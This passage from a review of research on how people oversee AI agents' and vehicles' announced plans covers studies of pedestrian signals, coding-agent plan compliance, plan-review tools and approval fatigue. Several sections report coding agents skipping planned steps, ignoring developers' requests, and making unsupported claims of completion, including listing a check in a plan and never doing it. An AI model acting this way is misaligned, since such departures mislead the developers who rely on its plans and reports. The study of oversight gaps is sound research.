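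In another condition, people chose a step from which the model should rewrite the plan. They then judged 69% of plans correctly, down from 76%, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.285). Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the revised plans less critically because they assumed the revision had fixed the errors. The same model wrote the revised plans, and half of the plans in this condition were wrong too.

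A clearer layout doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The 2026 study *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions beside a record of the agent's actions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were reviewing completed work, so the result may not hold for plans.

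To measure how well people review plans, researchers need to plant errors that are neither obvious nor impossible to find. If they used only glaring errors, they would overestimate how well people supervise real systems. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-written plans for writing tasks, some with missing or incorrect steps and some without errors. The planted errors were ones that could come from misreading the task or reasoning incompletely. All participants saw the same plans.

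### When trust should fall

An announcement that reveals a flaw should usually lower trust. If a drone announces a left turn that would hit a cable and the operator stops it, the operator has learned of the flaw with little harm done.

In Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiment, people rated their trust in the language model at 3.97 out of 7 before learning whether its plan was right, compared with 5.68 for a conventional planning program that was always right (p < 0.001). After they learned, the ratings were 3.85 for the language model and 6.27 for the planning program. Each person judged two plans from each planner, so some of the initial gap may come from learning the outcome of the first plan rather than from seeing flaws in the second. Either way, people placed more trust in the planner that performed better. Participants in He's study, who were not told whether the plans were right, trusted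 flawed and sound plans about equally.

How far trust should fall depends on the system's record. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next plan is flawed is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated chance of a flaw = (flawed plans seen + 1) / (all plans seen + 2)

Suppose the operator has seen 48 sound turns, four of them near cables, before the drone announces the bad one. Over all turns, the estimated chance of a bad turn rises from 1 in 50 (2%) to 2 in 51 (about 4%). Near cables, it rises from 1 in 6 (17%) to 2 in 7 (29%). Away from cables, the record of 44 sound turns hasn't changed, so the estimate stays at about 2%. The operator should therefore become much more careful near cables and carry on as before elsewhere, which is the specific kind of trust that Lee and See recommend. The estimates near cables are rough because they rest on so few turns.

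People may not adjust so precisely. He and colleagues warn that users who discover a convincing but wrong plan may trust the agent much less and stop using it, even for tasks it does well. They base this warning on earlier research into how people react to algorithms' mistakes, and their own experiment did not test it. An operator who grounds the drone after one bad turn near a cable would lose its help on the turns it handles safely. To avoid that, the operator needs to know why the plan was wrong.

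## What happens when the system does not do what it announced?

When a system does something other than what it announced, some people still act on the announcement because they commit before they can see what the system is doing. The clearest evidence comes from pedestrians. In one simulator experiment, a car signalled that it would give way but drove on, and 35% of participants walked into the road. Trust fell sharply after such failures, then mostly recovered within a few encounters. When a robot explained why it was leaving its planned route, people kept trusting it, even when leaving the route was a mistake.

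### A car that signals and doesn't brake

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people cross a virtual street 50 times each. Participants crossed by walking in a nine-metre room that displayed the street around them. Each time, a driverless car came round a blind corner at 30 miles an hour. A band of white light on its body could pulse to signal that it was giving way. For half of the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after.

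In the first 36 crossings, the car gave way all 18 times the light was on. With the light off, it gave way six times and drove on 12 times. Participants had also read beforehand what the light meant. On the 37th crossing, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. The same thing happened on the 50th and last crossing.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues left seven people out of the main analysis because they had often walked in front of cars that weren't giving way. Of the remaining 53, 35% walked into the road at the first failure, and the virtual car hit some of them more than a metre into the road. Those who walked out were not generally reckless, since they had almost never been on the road when a car without a light drove past.

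The pedestrians had very little time to correct the mistake. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds, about as long as an adult needs to walk across a 4.2-metre lane. Recordings of people's movements show that almost everyone stopped at the edge of the road first. Those who were on the road when the car passed had set off as soon as the light came on and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing.

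Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to be more dangerous. People used to it had learned to set off before the car slowed, and on normal crossings they entered the road sooner than people who saw the late light (p = 0.003). But the two groups did not differ significantly at the first failure. People used to the late light had always had a second to see the car braking before the light came on, but many of them apparently never came to depend on seeing the car brake.

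A real car could cause the same mistake even when its light works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that signals because it is stopping for someone further down the road. The signal is accurate, but a pedestrian standing closer may think it is meant for them.

### Weighing the light against the car's movement

An earlier and much smaller experiment had a more reassuring result. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people each made twelve crossings in virtual reality. A display on the front of the car showed a green figure when the car was going to stop and a yellow hand when it was going to drive on. For nine people, the display was false once, on the ninth crossing. For about half of them, the car showed the green figure but drove on, and for the rest it showed the hand but stopped. None of the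 nine stepped into the road.

That leaves only four or five people who saw a false green figure. If each had a 35% chance of stepping out, as in the larger experiment, the chance that none would is between 12% and 18%, so the two results are compatible. Those who saw the yellow hand kept waiting even after the car had stopped, so that error delayed them slightly, whereas a false green figure could have led to a collision.

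On the other 207 crossings, everyone did what the display indicated. This doesn't show how much they relied on it, because the car's movement always gave them the same information. To measure that reliance, researchers have to vary the display and the movement independently.

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people short online videos of a small car or a bus approaching through an area shared by vehicles and pedestrians. The vehicle either braked or kept going at 30 kilometres an hour. It had no light, a steady light that meant only that it was driving itself, or a pulsing light that meant it would give way. Each video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, and people rated how willing they were to cross in front of it, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

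| Vehicle | No light | Pulsing light | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, braking | 3.96 | 5.75 | 1.79 |
| Small car, not braking | 1.89 | 3.55 | 1.66 |
| Bus, braking | 3.78 | 5.67 | 1.89 |
| Bus, not braking | 1.66 | 3.54 | 1.88 |

People were almost as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that showed the false light without slowing down as in front of one that braked without a light. The light raised their willingness by about the same amount whether or not the vehicle braked (p = 0.84 for the difference). If people had used the movement to check the light, the light should have had much less effect when the vehicle kept its speed. They seem instead to have treated light and movement as separate reasons to cross and added them up.

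Participants gave ratings rather than stepping into a road, and even with the false light the average ratings stayed just below the middle of the scale. Braking is also harder to judge in a video on a home computer, which may have made people rely more on the light. Lau and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues, in which pedestrians in a more realistic setting relied mainly on the car's movement when it contradicted the light.

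### A true signal from the wrong car

A pedestrian can also be in danger when every signal is accurate. On a two-lane road, one car may stop and signal while a car in the other lane drives on. A pedestrian who sees the signal and forgets about the other lane is wrongly applying one car's signal to the whole road.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied this with 45 people in virtual reality. An eHMI, or external human–machine interface, is a display on the outside of a vehicle. Participants had to cross two lanes of driverless cars travelling at 14 kilometres an hour. Cars that were giving way could show "Walk" or "Braking", and cars that were not could show "Stop" or "Driving". Some cars showed nothing.

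Ye and colleagues tracked where people looked. They counted a person as misled if that person looked only unusually briefly at the car that kept driving and also waited an unusually short time before crossing its lane. The next table gives the share of people misled in each situation.

| Signal on the car giving way | Other car shows nothing | Other car shows "Driving" | Other car shows "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
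| "Walk", in the far lane | 53% | 9% | 47% |
| "Braking", in the far lane | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| "Walk", in the near lane | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| "Braking", in the near lane | 16% | 29% | 31% |

(One sentence in the paper attributes the 47% to a near car showing "Driving", but the paper's detailed results and its regression analysis fit "Stop".)

When the other car showed nothing, "Walk" misled far more people than "Braking", probably because of the wording. "Braking" announces what one car is doing, which stays true whatever happens in the next lane. "Walk" recommends that the pedestrian cross, which is good advice only if every other car stops too, and the car showing the message may be unable to determine that.

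But in the bottom row, "Braking" misled about 30% of people when the car in the far lane had its own display, compared with 4% for "Walk". Ye and colleagues also found that "Braking" and "Driving" generally took more effort to interpret, and that displays in both lanes made people wait longer than no displays. Perhaps people who had to interpret several messages had less attention left for the far lane, but the experiment didn't test this.

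Someone who judged the gap quickly and correctly would also look and wait only briefly, so Ye and colleagues may have counted some people as misled who were not. Still, their measure does seem to identify riskier crossings. People counted as misled were more likely to have a serious conflict, in which a car reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after they had left it. The link was clearer for cars in the near lane (p < 0.001) than in the far lane (p < 0.05).

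### How far trust falls, and how quickly it returns

After every crossing, Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in the car's behaviour and appearance from 1 to 10. Average trust was between 1.6 and 2.4 after the two failures. It rose again as soon as the light became accurate, but over the twelve crossings between the failures it stayed somewhat lower than before the first one. This drop was clear in one of the two groups (p < 0.001) and borderline in the other (p = 0.057).

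Trust returned even faster in the small experiment by Holländer and colleagues. People's trust in the display and confidence in the car fell sharply on the ninth crossing and recovered on the tenth. At the end, only two of the nine people who had seen a false display said the car had not behaved as they expected. They were answering a single yes-or-no question about all twelve crossings, so some of the others may have remembered the error and decided it didn't matter much.

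Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much trust should change. After 18 accurate lights, the rule puts the chance that the next one is false at 1 in 20 (5%). One false light raises this to 2 in 21 (about 10%), and six more accurate ones lower it to 2 in 27 (about 7%). By this estimate, trust should fall moderately and return slowly. The ratings swung much more, perhaps because the question led people to rate the car they had just met and not cars with lights in general.

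Even a 5% chance of being hit is far too high for anyone to step out without checking that the car is slowing, so it matters most whether people start to check after a failure. Contrary to what Kaleefathullah and colleagues had predicted, nobody who was used to the early light walked into the road at the second failure, but some of those who were used to the late light did (p = 0.019).

They suggest that people who saw the early light learned from the first failure to wait a moment and watch the car. The late light came on when the car was already closer, which may have left people too little time to develop this habit. If so, an early announcement helps by giving people time to verify it, although they may use that time only after a bad experience. The second failure came just 13 crossings after the first, so the experiment can't show how long the caution would last.

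Holländer and colleagues cite work by Itoh and colleagues in which trust recovered quickly after isolated malfunctions, but people who experienced more malfunctions seemed to become less sensitive to them. A drone operator who has seen five harmless wrong turns might come to regard them as normal and pay less attention to the sixth.

### A robot that explains why it changed the plan

In the pedestrian experiments, the car gave no sign that its announcement no longer held. A system that changes its plan for a reason can explain why. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested how such an explanation affects trust. In a virtual military mission, 82 people, most of them university students, followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. Along the way, they had to count red and blue barrels that might be bombs.

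Participants first watched a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge. The instructions said to follow the plan strictly because it had been agreed with the helicopter pilot. The robot took this route in a training mission, but in the main mission it turned off towards the riverbed, which participants could not yet see.

The robot said nothing to half of the participants on either mission. It gave the other half regular spoken updates, such as "Moving to location: left turn". When it left the route, it told them why: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." It then announced a right turn, in effect replacing the old plan with a new one.

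Kox and colleagues measured trust with eleven questions about the robot's ability, goodwill and integrity, on a seven-point scale. Trust fell when the robot left the route without explanation and stayed stable when it explained itself. Just after the turn, the group that heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher than the group that did not (p < 0.001). The explanation did not increase people's workload or make them worse at counting barrels.

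The robot's updates made no difference to trust during training, when everything went as planned. Kox and colleagues think this is because participants had already seen the route, so the updates added little. This result also counts against the objection that people simply preferred a robot that talked, because only one group heard a voice, yet the groups differed in trust only when the robot had something unexpected to explain.

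Participants then learned either that the riverbed was dry and the team arrived two minutes early, or that it had turned to quicksand and the team missed the helicopter. A good outcome raised trust and a bad one lowered it, whether or not the robot had explained itself. By the end, trust was 1.6 points higher after a good outcome than after a bad one (p < 0.001), and still 0.8 points higher for the robot that explained itself than for the silent one (p = 0.003). Participants trusted a robot that left the route silently and succeeded about as much as one that explained itself and failed (the difference was not significant, p = 0.138).

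One weakness of the explanation is that it protected trust whether the robot's change of plan was sensible or disastrous. In the version with quicksand, the robot's reason was wrong because the river had not fully dried up. But until people learned the outcome, they trusted the robot about equally in both versions (p = 0.506). They couldn't judge the reason because the river was out of sight when the robot spoke.

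The robot's message also didn't mention whether the helicopter pilot knew of the change, which participants had reason to care about because they knew the route had been agreed with the pilot. A person supervising the robot should probably have stopped it and asked. Participants couldn't, because they depended on the robot for guidance and protection and had to stay close to it. The experiment therefore shows how explanations affect trust, but not whether they help people stop a bad deviation.

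Suppose the inspection drone has announced a left turn and then detects a cable. The message "Turning right instead because of a cable on the left" would keep the operator from mistaking the swerve for a malfunction. If the operator can see the cable on the camera feed, they can also check the drone's reason. If they can't, the message may reassure them without helping them judge the new turn. The message would also have to arrive early enough for the operator to act on it.

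### AI agents that depart from written plans

An AI agent can also depart from its plan. In an experiment by He and colleagues, an agent had a sound plan for a trip to Japan but usually chose an unsuitable itinerary. A written plan is just part of the text the language model reads. At each step, the model chooses its next action based on the latest results, and nothing forces that action to match the plan. As error messages and file contents accumulate, the plan may influence the model's choices less.

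In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely programming agents follow a plan. They analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent using one of four language models tried to fix a real software problem. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. Other runs used no plan or a version with phases removed, added or reordered.

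The agents were given these plans in their instructions and did not announce them themselves. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, since Liu and colleagues found that plans worked best when they matched how the model already tended to work. But an agent's own plan is no more binding than one it is given, so the study is still a useful warning.

Liu and colleagues combined three measures into one score:

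plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the share it first reached in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent does something extra. A score of 1 means the agent did everything in the plan, in order, and nothing else.

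The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways:

- Devstral-small went through the planned phases in order but added a good deal of other work.
- GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, added other work, and sometimes changed its approach depending on how hard the problem was.
- DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left out phases or did them in the wrong order.
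- DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely overall.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer agents may follow plans better. Compliance was also 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. On these problems, agents gave up early on reproducing the bug and checked their changes with the project's existing tests instead of writing new ones.

Agents followed their plans more closely on the problems they solved. This alone doesn't show that following the plan helped, because a hard problem could cause an agent both to depart from its plan and to fail. The comparisons between different instructions are stronger evidence. Agents solved fewer problems without a plan than with the standard plan, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. However, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

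A compliance score doesn't show which departures matter. Suppose the drone's plan is to fly left around the mast, go up to the antenna, take photographs and return to the field. On one flight, it skips the photographs and makes an extra landing in the car park. Coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 4/5, which gives a score of 0.77. On another, it carries out the whole plan in order but removes its height limits. That flight scores 0.93, although it would probably worry the operator much more.

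If a programming agent plans to write a test that reproduces a bug but skips it, a developer who treats the plan as a record of the work will believe the test exists. The agent's final report may not correct this belief. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which had coding agents build and improve other AI agents, found that the coding agents' recurring failures included unsupported claims of completion. Users also can't count on a model's written reasoning to reveal every departure from its plan, because recent research has found that this reasoning doesn't fully show what the model does and why.

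## How do people review the plans of AI agents?

Software developers often read an agent's plan quickly and selectively, and some treat it as a substitute for checking the finished code. When a plan is laid out for review, developers comment more on what the software should do and how to test it. Researchers don't yet know whether those comments prevent more mistakes, because the main experiment on this did not count errors.

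### From request to code

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes to a program before making them. Suppose a developer wants a bookmark manager to keep deleted bookmarks in a trash folder for 30 days. In plan mode, the work goes through four steps:

1. The agent reads the existing code. It finds the files that handle deletion, looks at how similar features work, and runs commands to trace how data gets from the database to the screen.
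2. It writes a plan that lists the files it intends to change and how.
3. The developer reads the plan and either approves it or asks for changes. If they ask for changes, the agent writes a new version and the developer reads that.
4. After approval, the agent edits the code.

This is consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the developer gives it once for a whole series of actions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the developer can decline the plan and keep planning, approve it and still review each edit, or approve it and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. In auto mode, the developer no longer sees most actions in advance.

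Planning and acting are not fully separate. The agent can run commands while it plans, and normally only its code edits have to wait for approval. A developer could also approve a plan by accident, because the keyboard shortcut that usually leaves plan mode approves the plan if the approval prompt is open.

### Skimming the plan or skimming the code

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent on them, or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result later.

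It can be reasonable to review either the plan or the code more closely than the other. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Someone who reviews this way will catch a flawed plan only after the agent has spent time on it. Another practitioner studied the plan and barely reviewed the code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before", and so may never notice that the agent departed from the plan. A third skipped a section of a plan and later said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes when deploying the software.

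Reading plans more carefully would not have solved every problem. Practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow, a restriction recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Such flaws don't show up when a developer compares the plan with the request or when the agent reads the code.

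Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their jobs, most of them several times a week. They identified four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- They planned with the agent, questioned its proposals and split large tasks into small ones.
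- They occasionally watched it work.
- They reviewed the result, which they discussed more than any other kind of oversight.

Developers rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick, which made it easy to wait for the result. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which leave more time for something to go wrong unnoticed.

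When reviewing an agent's work, five of the 17 developers assumed that the code was good if the plan looked good. One said that they "just look at the plan" and don't care what the agent does in between. Another found that checking every step took too long, so they wrote detailed specifications for the agent to follow. This shortcut works only if the agent follows the plan, which agents often fail to do, but it is appealing because a plan is much shorter than the code.

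Developers also took other shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each habit is elsewhere. Still, the interviews show that experienced users rely on plans for more than deciding whether to start.

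### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to question. An ordinary plan arrives as one long text, and a developer who objects to part of it has to explain in a chat which part they mean. Waypoint separates the plan into parts that the developer can comment on directly. It lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, the main decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected, and the tests the finished work should pass. It also lists the sources the agent could not reach, and hides most of the technical detail until the developer opens it.

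The developer can reject an assumption but does not have to approve each one. Felder and colleagues chose this design to avoid a long series of confirmations. One practitioner in the interviews said that such confirmations had trained them to keep pressing "Enter".

Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The features were a trash folder and manual sorting for a real bookmark manager whose code the developers had not seen. They worked on each plan until they thought the agent could carry it out reliably without them.

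| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests for clarification | 11 | 17 |
| Requests to change how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| All comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
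| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

The differences in time (p = 0.001), control (p = 0.004) and willingness (p = 0.035) were statistically significant. Review took more than twice as long with Waypoint, although developers sent plans back equally often with both systems (21 times each). Total comments rose by only about half, but comments on behaviour and testing rose from 13 to 35, a slightly larger proportional increase than in review time. Developers therefore spent at least some of the extra time on things that matter to the finished software.

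The developers were still selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions they made no comment or request. Some of the increase may have come from the set-up, because participants watched a tutorial on Waypoint's features just before using it and may have felt they ought to try them. Waypoint also changed both the content of the plans and how developers reviewed them, so the experiment can't show which features helped.

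Trust also rose, from 3.25 to 3.81 (p = 0.029), but scores on a quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly. Fifteen of the 16 developers still chose Waypoint as the system that gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and the quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. But developers became more willing to let the agent proceed without any measured gain in understanding, which is a concern if a plan turns out to be wrong.

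### What happened to the 32 plans

The developers stopped once they had accepted their plans. Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help, and every resulting program passed every test of the requested features. But so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether planning or reviewing had improved the software.

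In one case, an agent's program passed all the tests even though the agent had changed only the server and left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app. A developer who relied on the plan and the test results would have accepted an unfinished feature.

Felder and colleagues also traced 51 of the developers' requests that had made it into the accepted plans. The agents followed 42 of them (31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode). Most of the requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned testing, a final check, or working in stages. One developer had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement, and the agent put this comparison in the plan but never did it.

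The Waypoint programs came with more new tests (7.6 on average, compared with 3.3), but took longer to write (21.7 minutes, compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15, compared with $3.29).

None of these measures counts the errors developers caught. Felder and colleagues did not plant flaws in the plans or record how many the agents had introduced themselves. The nearest measure is the number of corrections or additions to the software's behaviour, which includes both new preferences, such as asking for a 30-day limit on the trash folder, and caught mistakes, such as pointing out that deleted bookmarks would still appear in searches. To find out whether Waypoint improves oversight, researchers would need to give developers some plans with known flaws and count how many of those flaws they stop with each system.

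### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove careless review

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit, et al., 2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that the software company Atlassian tested on its own engineers' work. HULA reads a task description, picks the files to change, and writes a plan for each file. Engineers can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes code only after they approve the plan.

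HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%. That could look like rubber-stamping, especially since only 41% of the engineers who answered a survey agreed that the plan accurately matched the task. But an approval rate depends on how good the plans are as well as on how carefully people read them:

approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − F) + q(1 − H)

Here q is the share of plans that are flawed. As before, H is the share of flawed plans that people stop, and F is the share of good plans that they stop. Suppose two engineers each review 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed:

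| Engineer | Flawed plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 82 |
| Careless | 4 of 20 | 14 of 80 | 82 |

Both reviewers approve 82% of the plans, but the first catches most of the flaws and the second is close to guessing. Telling them apart requires knowing which plans were flawed.

Engineers using HULA could also fix a plan before approving it, so the 433 approved plans may include many that started out flawed. Corrections were probably needed, since in a separate test on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, HULA without human help found on average only 30% of the files that engineers had changed.

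Approving a plan also committed engineers to little. HULA then produced code for 376 tasks, but engineers submitted only 95 of the results for review by colleagues and merged 56 into the company's software, or about 13 for every 100 approved plans. An engineer who expects to discard most of the code can reasonably approve a doubtful plan to see what it produces. But the low merge rate doesn't show that the approved plans were bad, since good plans can also lead to poor code.

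Approval rates also depend on whether people count only final plans or every version submitted. In the Waypoint experiment, developers approved all 32 final plans. But the agents had submitted 76 versions of those plans, and developers had asked for changes to 42 of those versions, so less than half of the versions were approved.

The same problem makes it hard to compare HULA with newer figures from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Developers ask for changes by declining a plan, so many of these rejections are probably requests for a revision. If each version had a 39% chance of rejection, about 85% of tasks would have an approved plan by the second version. That is close to HULA's 82%, so the two groups of users could be equally careful.

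### Approving one step at a time

Claude Code users reject single actions far less often than plans. When the agent asks permission to run a command or change a file, they refuse only 3% of the time. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably safe, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

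Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research firm for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that people had caught.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. But the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

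Anthropic had an interest in these results because they support a decision it announced in the same article, to make auto mode the default for most of its paid plans. The participants also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual. Still, many users in real projects had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of the active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without approval each time.

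People can oversee an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance towards stepping in when they objected. However, the number of interruptions, like the approval rate, doesn't show how many errors they caught.

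### Checking the plan, the steps or the result

Some errors arise only after a person has reviewed the plan. In the first of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve people used a web-browsing agent and could edit its plan before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people noticed. A plan to look up the prices and compare the totals would have been sound, but nobody reading it could have known that the agent would estimate a price.

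People can look for such errors in a record of the agent's steps, but a plausible record can mislead them just as a plausible plan can. In the second study, twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

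The list of requirements probably worked better because it drew attention to what the answer had to satisfy. But each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. In the third study, combining the list with the full record did not make people more accurate. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were also more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6).

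People can also miss defects when they check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

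Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks.
- In 40, they checked something related to the task's specific requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
- They fixed 26 of those defects, and two more that they found in other ways.

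Most people tried to check the agent's work, but many checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a club member's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The next table puts these results beside the earlier study by He and colleagues, in which people judged an agent's plans for everyday tasks.

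| What people checked | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A plan (He and colleagues) | Missing, merged or unusable steps | About 13% |
| A single command (Anthropic) | A dangerous command | 13.6% |
| A flowchart of completed steps (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) | A wrong answer | 39% |
| A list of requirements and assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) | A wrong answer | 65% |
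| Finished code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | A hidden defect | 39% |

The errors differed too much between studies for the table to show that people should skip the plan and check the result. Even within the programming study, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. People can also test a result, whereas with a plan they have to imagine what will happen. A fair comparison would follow the same errors through all three stages, which none of these studies did.

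Different stages are also better for catching different errors. A developer can best correct a misunderstanding of the request in the plan, before the agent builds on it. An invented price appears only in the steps or the answer, and a mistake in the refund calculation appears only in the code. Finding an error in the result may be too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a database.

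A plan can also improve later checks. If the plan for the club's software had included the test "a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero", a code reviewer would have known exactly what to try. Waypoint's lists of tests serve this purpose, but its developers never inspected the finished programs, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the lists would have helped them find defects.

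People also check more carefully after seeing the agent fail, but the effect may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

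## Do trainees and experienced operators respond differently?

Trainees and experienced operators probably respond differently, but no experiment appears to have given both groups the same announcements and counted how many flawed plans each stopped. The evidence comes from separate studies of beginners, cadets, railway signallers, fighter pilots and air traffic controllers. Experienced operators have a better idea of what a system should do next, which helps them recognise a bad action. But after years with a reliable system, they may check it less often.

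The gap matters because most of the laboratory evidence comes from students and other novices. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) give several reasons why such results may not apply to the workplace. Novices know little about the work and use the system only briefly, while some aspects of trust may take longer to develop. Their incentives only imitate those of real work. Laboratory systems also tend to be either on or off, whereas operators at work can often override one decision and leave the rest automated.

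### Beginners and a false course

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, came close to testing how beginners handle false announcements. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area and formed 30 teams to photograph targets from a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a "synthetic" pilot, actually a researcher following a script in another room. The participants exchanged text messages with the pilot but could not fly the drone. After 70 minutes of training, each team flew five 40-minute missions.

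In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the drone towards an enemy waypoint while the pilot's messages indicated that it was heading for the correct one. The team could detect the deviation by comparing the messages with the drone's actual course. They had ten minutes to report the problem to an intelligence contact, get back on course and take a good photograph.

In two earlier missions, the pilot misunderstood messages and either kept asking for information it had already received or flew at the wrong speed and altitude for the target. Teams' chances of overcoming the pilot's failure did not differ significantly across the three missions (p = 0.300), so there is no clear sign that false messages were harder to deal with than misunderstandings. But 30 teams are too few to rule out a difference, and the attack always came last, when teams were most practiced.

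### Training that raised trust and training that helped

Johnson and colleagues gave ten teams standard training, ten coordination training, and ten trust-calibration training. During the coordination teams' practice mission, the pilot set an example by sending or requesting essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The researchers told the trust-calibration teams that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, let them experience a delayed reply, and encouraged them to keep trying when it failed to respond.

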